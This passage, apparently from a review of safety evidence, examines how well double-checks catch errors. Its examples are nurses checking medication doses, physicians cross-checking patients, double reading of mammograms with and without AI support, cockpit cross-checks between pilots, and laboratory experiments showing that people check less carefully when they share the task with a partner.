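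In the Finnish study by Härkänen and colleagues (2015), observers watched 32 nurses give 1,058 doses on four wards. Nurses double-checked 81% of the doses, and the odds of an error were less than half as high for those doses (odds ratio 0.44, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.72). If one in four single-checked doses contained an error, about one in eight double-checked doses would.

That would be a large benefit, but the researchers did not assign which doses got a second check. Nurses may have skipped it when they were rushed, and rushed nurses make more errors anyway. The researchers also used stepwise regression, which keeps the factors most strongly linked to errors in the data at hand and tends to exaggerate those links. It is also unclear how the nurses double-checked. Koyama and colleagues list the checks as independent, but Westbrook's group says the Finnish study did not define double-checking.

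*Medical error in neonatal units*, a more recent Italian survey, compared 89 units that care for newborn babies. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Units with no double-check had 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against ISMP's selective approach, because taken literally it would mean that checking nothing is safer than checking the most dangerous drugs. More likely, units with a list of high-alert drugs also pay more attention to errors and report more of them.

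### What the observers saw in Sydney

Westbrook's observational study at the Sydney children's hospital avoided several of these problems. It covered 5,140 doses that 298 nurses gave to 1,523 children on nine wards. More than 95% of the nurses on those wards took part. The observers, who had nursing or pharmacy qualifications, recorded each drug, dose and check as it happened, without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer then compared their notes with the charts to identify errors. The reviewer didn't know which doses had been double-checked, so the reviewer's opinion of double-checking could not affect the count.

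Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 of them (1.0%). They did a primed double-check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231 (6.5%). A double-check was optional for the remaining 1,577 doses, which were mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics.

| Hospital policy | Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, not fully double-checked | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
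|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double-check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

When the policy required a double-check, doses had almost the same error rate whether or not they received one. Errors in double-checked doses were not clearly less serious either (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.65 to 1.15).

The data from Westbrook's group leave room for some benefit from primed double-checks, so they don't quite support the group's conclusion that these gave no additional safety benefit over single checks. If 71% of the doses without a full double-check contained an error, the confidence interval runs from about ten fewer faulty doses per 100 to four more. It excludes a benefit as large as the one in the simulation with 82 nurses, where independent pairs missed a third fewer errors than nurses checking alone.

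The comparison group had only 231 doses, and some of them had received most of a double-check, which would make any benefit harder to see. If nurses skipped the check for doses they found easy, those doses would have had fewer errors to begin with, and the study would underestimate the benefit. It would overestimate the benefit if nurses skipped the check because they were busy. Nurses followed the rule more often at weekends, which the researchers attribute partly to wards being less busy, and this gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, the nurses and the circumstances, but they could not measure every relevant difference.

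A second nurse may leave many errors behind partly because some happen after the check. A medication safety officer surveyed by Halligan and colleagues worried that checks cover the preparation of a drug but not how fast the pump delivers it. The Sydney researchers also counted departures from the manufacturer's instructions and from hospital policy as errors. If everyone on a ward prepares a drug the same wrong way, a second nurse may see nothing unusual. ISMP would call this an exogenous error.

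The study can't show what independent checks would achieve on a ward. Nurses did only 43 of them across 5,140 doses, so the researchers had to combine them with the primed checks.

### When nurses chose to double-check

Nurses double-checked 416 of the doses for which double-checking was optional under the policy, and these doses had fewer errors than the rest. The difference came from dose errors, which occurred 17.3 times per 100 double-checked doses and 29.0 times per 100 others. If double-checking caused the whole overall difference, it prevented one error for every 12 or 13 checks.

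Westbrook's explanation is that nurses know when they need help. Those with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, which suggests they asked when they were unsure. A colleague who gets such a request has more reason to look carefully than one doing a required check, which is one of many in a shift. This could also explain why newer nurses gained nothing from compulsory checks in the simulation.

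If nurses did ask for help with the hardest doses, the true benefit would be larger than the measured benefit, because those doses would have had more errors than average without help.

Confounding could produce the same pattern even if the check had no benefit. Nurses were more likely to choose a double-check after 6 p.m. and when they weren't multitasking. A nurse who has time to find a colleague also has time to measure a dose properly. Nurses also chose double-checks more often for medicines that patients didn't swallow, such as inhaled drugs. An inhaler delivers a fixed amount per puff, so a dose error is less likely than with a liquid that a nurse has to measure. The analysis adjusted for factors including time of day, multitasking and route, but no adjustment can fully capture how hurried a nurse felt or how careful that nurse usually is.

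The two results may not really differ from each other, even though only one was statistically significant. A standard test of the difference between the odds ratios of 0.71 and 0.89 gives a *p*-value of about 0.3, so chance could easily explain it. Combining the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an odds ratio of about 0.79 (0.64 to 0.97), though this figure is rough because many of the same nurses contributed to both results. The results are as consistent with a small benefit from all the double-checks as with a benefit from only the voluntary ones.

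Almost all of the voluntary checks were primed too, with only seven of the 416 done independently. If the voluntary checks did prevent errors, primed checks can be useful, and priming can't be the whole reason the required checks achieved so little.

### What British hospitals ask for

The Sydney hospital's policy explained in detail how to do an independent check and included a flow chart. Most English policies are much vaguer, and many require independence without explaining how to achieve it. Among the 82 that Halligan and colleagues examined, one of the clearer ones tells the second person not to "confirm the first person's answer until after they have performed the calculation". More commonly, a policy lists the five rights and requires two registered practitioners to check each one. Two nurses who read the label aloud together would meet that requirement.

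Other parts of the policies are just as loose. Of the 82 trusts, 64 require a double-check for complex calculations, but few define "complex". Some trusts apply their rule for children to patients under 12, while others don't give an age. Some allow patients to act as the second checker for their own insulin injections. Only four tell nurses to get a double-check when a medicine is unfamiliar. Requests of this kind might explain the better results for optional checks in Sydney.

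Halligan and colleagues also asked 48 medication safety officers how often practice followed their trust's policy. Only 4% said "always", while 29% said "most of the time", 33% "some of the time" and 6% "rarely". The rest were unsure or didn't answer. These are impressions from people who mostly don't give medicines themselves, but the answers are consistent with what observers have seen on wards.

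Many nurses may not know what the double-checking policy says. In *Nurses' knowledge about the double-checking process for medicines administration*, a survey at a British children's hospital, 30 of 48 nurses had seen a written version. Of the 35 who defined a double-check, one gave a definition that matched the policy. Fewer than half of the nurses who received the questionnaire returned it, and those who did may well have been the more interested ones.

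Clearer policies would be an easy improvement, but the Sydney results suggest they may not help much. Nurses there had step-by-step instructions and still checked independently only 1% of the time. They may not have read the instructions, or independence may be impractical when two people stand over the same syringe. The policy required the second nurse to check in the first nurse's presence, so independence depended on the first nurse saying nothing. Independent checking is easier in pharmacies because, as Alsulami and colleagues note, staff often leave finished items in a separate area for someone else to check later.

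### When a second doctor reviews a patient

Doctors also check each other's work, and a French trial called CHARMED found a clearer benefit than most of the nursing studies did. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) explains the reasoning behind the trial. On most hospital wards, several doctors see a patient during rounds, meetings and shift changes, but in an emergency department one doctor often manages the whole visit.

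In the trial, six emergency departments each spent ten days with cross-checking and ten days without it, a month apart. On cross-checking days, a research technician asked doctors to meet in pairs three times a day. Each doctor briefly described their current patients, and the other commented. According to ACEP Now's *Cross-checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events*, a typical meeting lasted nine minutes and covered seven patients.

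The researchers then looked for errors in the care of 1,680 randomly selected adults. *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) reports adverse events in 6.4% of patients during the cross-checking periods (54 of 840) and 10.7% during usual care (90 of 840). That is a relative reduction of 40% (confidence interval 12% to 59%), or one adverse event avoided for every 24 patients. Avoiding one event took about an hour of doctors' time, assuming both doctors gave their full attention for nine minutes and discussed each patient once.

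Currie and Hartshorn explain in *Systematic physician cross-checking between emergency department physicians* that "adverse event" here includes near misses, which are errors that could have harmed the patient but didn't, by luck or because someone intervened. Near misses fell by 47%. Preventable serious events fell by 29%, but the interval ran from a 57% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore provides good evidence that cross-checking reduces errors, but only weak evidence that it reduces injuries.

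The trial may also overstate the benefit. The reviewers who judged errors didn't know which period a patient came from, but they started from the medical records, and doctors who had just discussed a patient may have written fuller notes that made their decisions look better. There was no significant difference between patients whose doctors had actually discussed them and those whose doctors had not, but the discussed patients were sicker, so the comparison between randomized periods is more reliable. The trial covered only weekdays between 8:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., and it used a technician to bring the doctors together, a role most hospitals don't have.

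These cross-checks were not independent, because the second doctor heard the case from the first and could easily have adopted the same mistaken view. The meetings seem to have helped anyway. Part of the benefit may have come from the first doctor noticing a gap while explaining the case, and the trial can't separate that from the effect of the second doctor's advice.

### Two readers for a mammogram

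Breast cancer screening has the best data on second opinions, because researchers can follow women for two years or more to find out which cancers the readers missed. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 screening examinations, the first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, while two readers, with a further review to settle disagreements, found 73.9%.

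Two equally good readers whose misses were unrelated would together have found 87% of the cancers. In practice, the second reading found about 28% of the cancers that the first reader missed. This is very similar to the simulation with 82 nurses, in which the second nurse caught about a third of the missed errors. Some cancers are barely visible on the image, or not visible at all, so a second reader is likely to miss them too.

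The Danish readers found more cancers without causing more false alarms, correctly clearing about 98% of the women without cancer in both arrangements. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 examinations, the second reading found more cancers but also caused more false alarms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for more tests and found 616 cancers. Second readers, who could not see the first decision, recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer, so there were six or seven false alarms for each additional cancer.

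Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Cooper and colleagues cite English data showing that cancers found only by the second reader were smaller, looked less aggressive and were less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such a cancer early may save a life, or it may lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have caused harm.

### Replacing most second readers with software

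A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether software can take over much of the second reader's work in breast cancer screening. It randomized about 106,000 women, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, an AI system first estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the examinations with a low or intermediate risk, and two read those with a high risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

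Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the group with two radiologists, with the same rate of false alarms. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The detection rate in this trial is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the following two years. It rose mostly because more cancers were found at screening, rather than because fewer appeared afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. For every seven extra cancers found at screening with AI, about one fewer appeared between screenings.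 Some of the other six would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

Even so, the trial is strong evidence that hospitals don't need a second human for every examination. It can't show which part of the system helped most, because the software selected which examinations a second radiologist read and also directed both radiologists to suspicious areas. In November 2026, England began a three-year trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

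### How a second opinion differs from a nurse's confirmation

The second doctor or radiologist makes a judgment about the patient, whereas the second nurse usually just compares a medicine with an order. A radiologist who looks at the whole image can find a tumor that the first reader missed. A doctor who hears about a feverish patient can ask whether anyone has considered sepsis.

Screening programs also make independence much easier, because two radiologists can read the same image at different times without interrupting each other. Cooper and colleagues describe how, at the English centers that hide the first reader's decision, the software replaces it with the word "Entered". To find it, the second reader would have to search the paper notes, and few have time. In Sydney, by contrast, a nurse had to hold back information while standing next to the person who needed to check it.

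English screening centers also have a set procedure for disagreements, whereas two nurses normally settle theirs at the bedside, where the more senior one may prevail. English mammogram readers must examine images from at least 5,000 women a year, while the second nurse is often whoever is free.

Hospitals could copy some of this for medicines. When a drug needs a difficult calculation, the electronic record could hide the first nurse's answer until the second nurse enters one, and send any disagreement to a pharmacist. This would make the second calculation independent without relying on the first nurse to keep the answer private.

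## How often do pilots catch each other's errors?

An airline pilot's second checker sits in the next seat for the whole flight, unlike a nurse who is called over to check a syringe. But when a researcher watched 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit's spare seat, somebody corrected only 18% of the deviations from procedure that he recorded. The rate was 35% for deviations in operating the aircraft itself. The great majority of all deviations had no visible effect on the flight.

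### How the checks work

A callout is a short announcement that the pilot monitoring must make at a set point, such as saying "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. That callout prompts the pilot flying to watch what the autopilot does next and confirms that both pilots have the same altitude in mind.

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes a typical checklist, in which both pilots look at each item. The pilot flying answers "landing gear" with "down, three green", meaning that three lights show the wheels are locked in place, and the pilot monitoring then looks too. Many of these items have already been checked once, because a pilot first goes through the switches from memory in a fixed order, called a flow, and the checklist then repeats the most critical ones.

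When pilots cross-check a new altitude setting, the second pilot has usually heard the controller's instruction too and can compare the setting with it instead of relying on the first pilot's word. Some airlines use a stricter version called "point and shoot", in which one pilot points to the new number and the other confirms it aloud.

A single error can still get past several of these checks. In August 2005, maintenance staff apparently left the pressurization system of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 on its manual setting. The pilots missed this when they set up the cockpit, and again during two checklists. As the aircraft climbed, they mistook the warning horn for a different alarm and then passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, explain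 how a careful crew could miss the setting. The switches on that panel are almost always in the right position, and the pressure gauge had moved enough to look normal at a glance.

### What accident and incident reports leave out

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analyzed 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that it had blamed at least partly on the crew. In 31 of them (84%), someone in the cockpit failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. The NTSB counted 70 such failures: in 53, the unchallenged error was a cause of the accident, and in another 12 it contributed.

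Crews were especially likely to leave bad decisions unchallenged. Such decisions made up 22% of the errors a colleague could have challenged but 40% of those the NTSB recorded as unchallenged. In a common example, the captain continued an approach to the runway when he should have abandoned it. The NTSB suggests that a first officer may find this hard to challenge because it is not obvious when doing nothing becomes an error, and because speaking up means questioning the captain's judgment.

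Errors that pilots catch rarely end in an accident, so the 84% figure does not mean that pilots usually miss errors. Suppose pilots make 1,000 dangerous errors a year, and one in 100 of those that nobody catches causes a crash. There would be five crashes if second pilots caught half of the errors, and one if they caught 90%. In both cases, investigators would find an uncaught error behind every crash. The same problem applies to the Flight Safety Foundation's finding that 63% of approach and landing accidents involved inadequate monitoring and cross-checking.

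The success rate can't be calculated from the errors within the accidents either. The NTSB found 232 errors that someone could have challenged and 70 failures to do so, but crews didn't necessarily challenge the other 162. For some of those, investigators had too little evidence to tell, and they sometimes counted several unchallenged errors as one failure when the errors were similar and made at nearly the same moment. They also couldn't determine whether a silent colleague had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing.

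*What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, analyzed 200 reports of monitoring lapses submitted to a NASA database between 1992 and 1996. Of the 187 reports that explained how the lapse was discovered, 100 credited the crew, 84 air traffic control and 23 a cockpit alarm, with some naming more than one. Aircraft that strayed from their assigned altitude did so by an average of 1,100 feet, slightly more than the 1,000 feet that normally separates aircraft vertically. Like hospital incident reports, these leave out lapses that nobody noticed, and pilots may be more willing to report a lapse that a controller has already seen.

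### Sixty ordinary flights

Measuring how often crews catch errors requires watching ordinary flights. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. He recorded every deviation he could see from the airline's written procedures, however minor. He and Dismukes use the word "deviations" because some were not errors. For example, a pilot who skips a routine callout to answer air traffic control may be making the right choice.

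Berman recorded 899 deviations. The average was 15 per flight, but individual flights ranged from 1 to 38.

| What the deviation affected | Example | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the aircraft | A switch in the wrong position | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Using a checklist | Answering without looking | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring | A missed callout | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| All | | 899 | 161 (18%) |

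Air traffic controllers made 17 of the 161 corrections, and Berman himself made 11. On one flight, the first officer swapped the digits of a heading while the captain was busy steering onto the runway, and Berman spoke up because the aircraft might have turned toward other traffic after take-off. The two pilots corrected 129 deviations, or 14% of the total, but this includes pilots correcting themselves. Dismukes and Berman credit 63% of the corrections to the other pilot, so the second person caught only about 11% of all deviations.

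The overall rate is low partly because so many of the deviations were lapses in monitoring. On 137 occasions, pilots missed the "1,000 feet to go" callout or made it only after an automatic chime had sounded, when a correction was no longer useful. But excluding those cases would raise the rate only to about 20%. Pilots also skipped 113 required verifications of a setting or instrument, and somebody corrected just one of these omissions.

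The 35% rate for operating the aircraft is a better measure of how well crews catch errors that matter. It isn't directly comparable with the rate in the larger simulation, where second nurses caught roughly one-third of missed errors, because it includes cases where pilots corrected their own errors or controllers pointed them out.

The rate also depended heavily on how visible the problem was. Somebody corrected 14 of 18 wrong entries on the panel that gives the autopilot its targets, 25 of 33 problems in coordinating with air traffic control, and 32 of 62 cases where switches or systems were set incorrectly. But somebody corrected only 3 of 57 failures to plan for or respond to a possible problem, such as a slippery runway. A missing plan may not matter until the crew needs it, whereas an aircraft that turns the wrong way soon attracts attention.

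Pilots also failed to challenge poor approaches on these flights, as they had in the NTSB's accidents. Eleven of the 60 flights had an "unstabilized" approach, meaning that the aircraft was, for example, too fast or too high at a set point before landing. On eight of these, the crew continued past the point where the airline's rules required them to abandon the landing and climb away. All eight crews got the aircraft under proper control before touchdown, but one did so only 200 feet above the ground and landed too far down the runway.

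Berman's counts are approximate. He was the only observer, so nobody could test whether another person would have recorded the same deviations. He could see which way a pilot's head was turned but not exactly where the pilot was looking. He also noticed more problems with procedures and checklists in the aircraft he knew best. The pilots knew he was watching, which may have made them more careful.

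### Why other studies found higher rates

Dismukes and Berman compare their 18% with two earlier results. Klinect and colleagues (1999) reported that crews trapped 36% of errors during line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride on normal flights. In a simulator study, Thomas and Petrilli (2006) found that crews detected and dealt with 63%.

Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) report in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* that, across an archive of more than 2,000 audited flights, crews failed to detect 64% of their unintentional errors. This figure matches the audits, but it may not be independent confirmation because the archive could include the flights that Klinect and colleagues studied.

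Much of the difference between 18% and 36% probably comes from what the observers chose to record. Klinect and colleagues counted 1.84 errors per flight, while Berman counted 15 deviations, including far more small lapses, which people have less reason to correct. The crews in Klinect's audit trapped 36% of their errors, or about 0.7 per flight. On Berman's flights, somebody corrected about 2.7 deviations per flight, four times as many, so his lower percentage doesn't show that his crews were less alert.

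The simulator result is higher still, but a simulator lacks some of the pressures of a real flight, such as the need to depart on time. The trapping rate varies with which errors researchers count, how visible those errors are and how much else the crew has to do.

### Why most deviations did no harm

For 31 of the 60 flights, Dismukes and Berman traced what happened after each deviation. Of 518 deviations, 460 (89%) had no discernible outcome apart from weakening a safeguard. Another 12 led to further errors, and 44 put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or an incorrectly set system.

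This is reassuring about air travel, but only indirectly about double-checks. If a pilot misses the altitude callout but the autopilot levels off correctly, the autopilot has kept the flight safe. If the autopilot is wrongly set, a controller or a collision warning may still prevent an accident. The second pilot is one of several safeguards and matters most when the others have failed.

Deviations were also rare compared with the number of chances to make one. One of the airlines had 197 challenges and responses on its checklists for a single flight. An average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be about 1.6% of those items. Dismukes and Berman estimate that the true rate was well below 1%, because pilots can get each item wrong in several ways. But some tasks went wrong much more often. By their estimate, pilots missed the "1,000 feet to go" callout about a third of the time.

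Better checking could help most with the undesired states. According to a safety audit from 2000, cited by Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, more effective monitoring and cross-checking could have eliminated 19% of errors but 69% of undesired states. These percentages rest on judgments about what a more attentive crew would have noticed, so they are less certain than counts of what crews did.

### Captains and first officers

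The captain is in command whichever pilot is flying. On the flights Berman studied, captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers who were monitoring caught 12.1% of the captain's, a statistically significant difference.

First officers do not seem to be worse at noticing errors in general. Captains corrected 64 deviations and first officers corrected 65, although first officers had the monitoring role on 37 of the 60 flights. Flying pilots of both ranks caught fewer than 10% of the monitoring pilot's deviations. In the 200 incident reports, rank made little difference to who detected the lapse.

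Berman couldn't tell from the spare seat whether first officers missed the captain's errors or noticed them and kept quiet. Simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite suggest that rank affects how readily and directly pilots speak up. Captains tended to correct a first officer with a command, while first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. When researchers asked pilots of both ranks why they had let an error pass, they most often said that it seemed too minor to mention, and next most often that they hadn't noticed it.

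Flight difficulty may also explain part of the gap. Captains flew more of the observed legs than first officers, and Dismukes and Berman note that captains may choose to fly when the weather is bad. If so, first officers were more often the ones monitoring on the hardest flights, when they had the least attention to spare.

Pilots who don't know each other may also find it harder to work as a team. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations, compared with 14.2 for other crews, although only eight flights had such a crew and the difference was borderline statistically significant. In the NTSB study, 7 of the 16 accidents for which this was known happened on the pilots' first flight together, compared with about one in seven of Berman's flights.

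### Calculating take-off speeds twice

Most cockpit checks are not independent, because both pilots can see the same display and hear each other's answers. Take-off calculations are an exception if each pilot does them separately.

Suppose an aircraft weighs 73 tonnes and should lift its nose at 145 knots. One pilot types 63 tonnes by mistake. The speed needed for take-off rises roughly with the square root of the aircraft's weight, so the computer gives about 135 knots. If the pilot uses that figure, he or she will raise the nose about ten knots too slow. The other pilot enters the weight separately and gets 145 knots, and the two then compare their answers.

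This comparison is a stronger check than an ordinary inspection, in which a mistake gets through if the second person overlooks it. Here, a typing error gets through only if both pilots make the same one or fail to compare their results. Suppose each pilot mistypes the weight on one flight in 500. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will mistype it on one flight in 250,000, and even then their results will usually differ.

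But the check cannot catch an error in the document that both pilots copy from. If that document gives the wrong weight on one flight in 5,000, both pilots will calculate the same wrong speed on that flight and agree. With these figures, separate calculations would cut flights with wrong take-off data from about 22 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and nearly all of those left would come from the shared document. To catch them, a pilot would have to realize that 135 knots is too slow for a full aircraft. Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend this kind of plausibility review for hospitals.

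Pilots also need time free from other tasks to do the check. Dismukes and Berman criticize a procedure that had pilots compare the final weight figures with the flight computer just after leaving the gate, when they were usually starting the engines and beginning to taxi. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes describe a related conflict, in which a first officer must enter take-off data while watching where the captain is steering. If the first officer prioritizes watching, the captain may notice only that the data are late.

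### What a second pilot adds

Watching two-pilot crews can't show what would have happened with one pilot. The NASA and FAA simulator experiment that pilots' unions cite compared flights with one and two pilots, but it didn't separate the benefit of catching errors from the benefit of sharing the work.

European researchers have looked more specifically at the loss of cross-checking. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a large survey of pilots, industry interviews and two simulator experiments based on solo periods of 150 minutes.

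In the experiment on system failures, almost all the participants worried about the lack of monitoring and cross-checking. One pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. Nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned and the two used a structured decision method to review the facts, options and risks together. Here a second person caught an error the first had missed, but one case can't show how often that happens.

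Rutten and colleagues think software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every task and decision that a second pilot can review. They found no technical or procedural substitute for the rest. A lone pilot would have to check their own work and might repeat the same mistake.

Some of the other problems are unrelated to double-checking. In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, and the detection systems they reviewed were less reliable than a person. A pilot who has just woken up may also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. In one of the experiments, though, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just ended a solo period early. This was a mild test, because the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when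 the fire began.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that solo cruising is as safe as cruising with two pilots. They did not show that it is dangerous, and they lacked details of some of the systems that manufacturers plan to install. Their conclusion still affected policy. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency paused work on new rules until cockpit technology can match the safety of two pilots.

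### Making errors easier to catch

Telling pilots to pay more attention is unlikely to achieve much. Dismukes and Berman note that pilots seldom find out when their monitoring has slipped, because a lapse usually has no consequences. They suggest changing procedures and training instead.

One suggestion is to specify what the pilot monitoring should say. That pilot didn't announce exactly how far an unstabilized approach was from its target, for example "we're twenty knots fast", on any of the 60 flights, and the airlines' rules didn't require it. A precise callout gives a busy colleague something to act on, and a first officer may find it easier to state a number than to criticize a captain. Dismukes and Berman also mention a proposal for challenges that escalate from a question to an emergency warning.

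Before a flight, captains can make it easier for the first officer to speak up later. Some say that they expect to make errors and that it is the first officer's job to point them out, so a first officer who challenges the captain is doing what the captain asked.

Training can include deliberate errors. In 1994, the NTSB recommended that airlines let crews practice monitoring and challenging in simulators, and suggested having the flying pilot make a planned mistake. US Airways later had instructors introduce subtle faults, such as an autopilot that fails to level off. According to Sumwalt and colleagues, students often missed the first fault and sometimes the second, but by the third session they usually understood why monitoring matters. This account comes from people who helped run the program, and it has no comparison group.

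US Airways also moved other work away from the busiest parts of the flight. In the incident reports, 76% of monitoring lapses began while the aircraft was climbing, descending or about to descend, so the airline asked pilots to discuss the landing before leaving cruising altitude. In its audits, crews who left the discussion until later made 1.6 times as many errors during the descent and landing. The delay may not have caused all the extra errors, because busy crews were probably more likely to postpone the discussion.

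Other countermeasures reduce how much pilots have to check. Some electronic checklists sense whether a switch is in the right position and direct the crew to the items that still need attention. Only one of Berman's 60 flights had an electronic checklist, so he and Dismukes couldn't compare deviation rates for electronic and paper checklists.

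## Do people check less carefully when someone else checks too?

People sometimes check less carefully when they know a colleague is checking too. In experiments at the Technische Universität Berlin, students who shared a monitoring task with a partner checked about a quarter less than students working alone. The drop disappeared when they expected feedback on their own performance. There was also no drop when two people checked one after the other without seeing each other's results.

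### Why a second checker misses an error

Suppose a nurse draws up 2.8 ml of morphine instead of the 0.28 ml the patient needs, and a colleague signs the chart to confirm the dose. The colleague may have only glanced at the syringe, trusting that the first nurse had checked it. They may have looked properly but seen the number they expected because they had just heard "0.28". Or they may have noticed the mistake but not wanted to contradict a more senior nurse. These failures need different remedies, but the signature doesn't show which one occurred.

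| Explanation | What would reveal it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort because responsibility is shared | People do fewer checks once they know they have a partner, even if they never see the partner's results | Feedback on each person's own performance |
| Expectation set by the first result | People look just as hard, but miss more errors after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing none | Hiding the first answer |
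| Reluctance to challenge a senior | People privately record an error but don't mention it aloud | A rule for disagreements, or hiding who checked first |

Seeing a reliable colleague's answer may sway a checker's judgment and also lead them to search less, so hiding the answer can help prevent both. To separate these effects, researchers have to measure what people do, such as how long they look, as well as how many errors they find.

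In the trial with 82 nurses, the nurses who did worse in pairs were first checkers, who had no earlier answer to influence them. This suggests that shared responsibility caused part of the shortfall.

### Sharing a task with a silent partner

The Berlin experiments measured effort directly. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) put 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each person had to work out how much of each chemical to order, open and close valves to change the coolant, and monitor an automatic system, all at the same time.

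The system would report, for example, that the temperature in a reaction chamber was high and that the system was about to lower it. To verify this, a participant had to click on two readings. Anyone who did nothing for five seconds moved on to the next chamber. There were 144 of these trials in 48 minutes, and the system made no mistakes, although the researchers had told participants that it was not perfect.

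Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's combined result would count. A partition separated them, and they couldn't talk or see each other's results. Expectation and deference therefore can't explain any difference in how much the two groups checked.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 trials, while each member of a pair checked an average of 85. At least one member of the pair did a full check in 125 trials. If both members had checked as many trials as people working alone, and had chosen them independently, they would have covered 137. Pairs therefore got about half of the gain expected from adding a second person.

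Cymek and colleagues also concluded that loafing can eliminate the benefit of a second person, because 125 was not significantly more than 112 (*p* = 0.18). The experiment was too small to support that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published test, runs from about 6 fewer trials to 31 more, so the full gain of 25 remains possible. The test also appears to count each pair's score twice, in which case the true interval is wider. The evidence that individuals reduced their effort is stronger, though the size of that drop is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2 trials to 53.

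The gap grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and members of pairs checked slightly less. Pairs lost most of the clear lead they had in the first four-minute blocks. Boredom alone can't explain this, because everybody did the same tasks for the same length of time.

People working in pairs felt less solely responsible for the monitoring, as the researchers intended, but reported about as much motivation as people working alone. A hospital that asks its nurses whether they try less hard in pairs may therefore get a misleading answer.

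### Expecting feedback

If shared responsibility reduces effort, making each person answerable for their own work should restore it. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) tested this in a similar task with 46 participants. Those with a partner checked the system less than those without one and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller when participants with a partner expected the researchers to track their individual performance and report it to them afterwards.

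Cymek repeated the test in two more experiments, published as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and as pairs they did no better than one person. Participants who shared the task but expected individual feedback did about as well as those working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person.

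This is good evidence that accountability matters, because the task and the partner stayed the same and only the expected feedback changed. It also suggests that hospitals can prevent some of the loss. But these were laboratory sessions, so they can't show whether the effect would last for months.

To give nurses individual feedback, a hospital would need to record each nurse's answer separately, because two signatures on a chart don't show which nurse found or missed an error. Telling a ward its overall error rate would be closer to the team evaluation, which didn't help.

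It would also need errors that it already knows about. Airport scanners solve this by inserting fake weapons into images of real bags, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. A hospital can't leave a real error in a syringe to see who notices, so it would have to rely on simulations.

### Checking one after the other

In the control-room experiments, both people monitored the system at the same time, but medicine checks more often happen in sequence. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which participants, one after the other, checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks.

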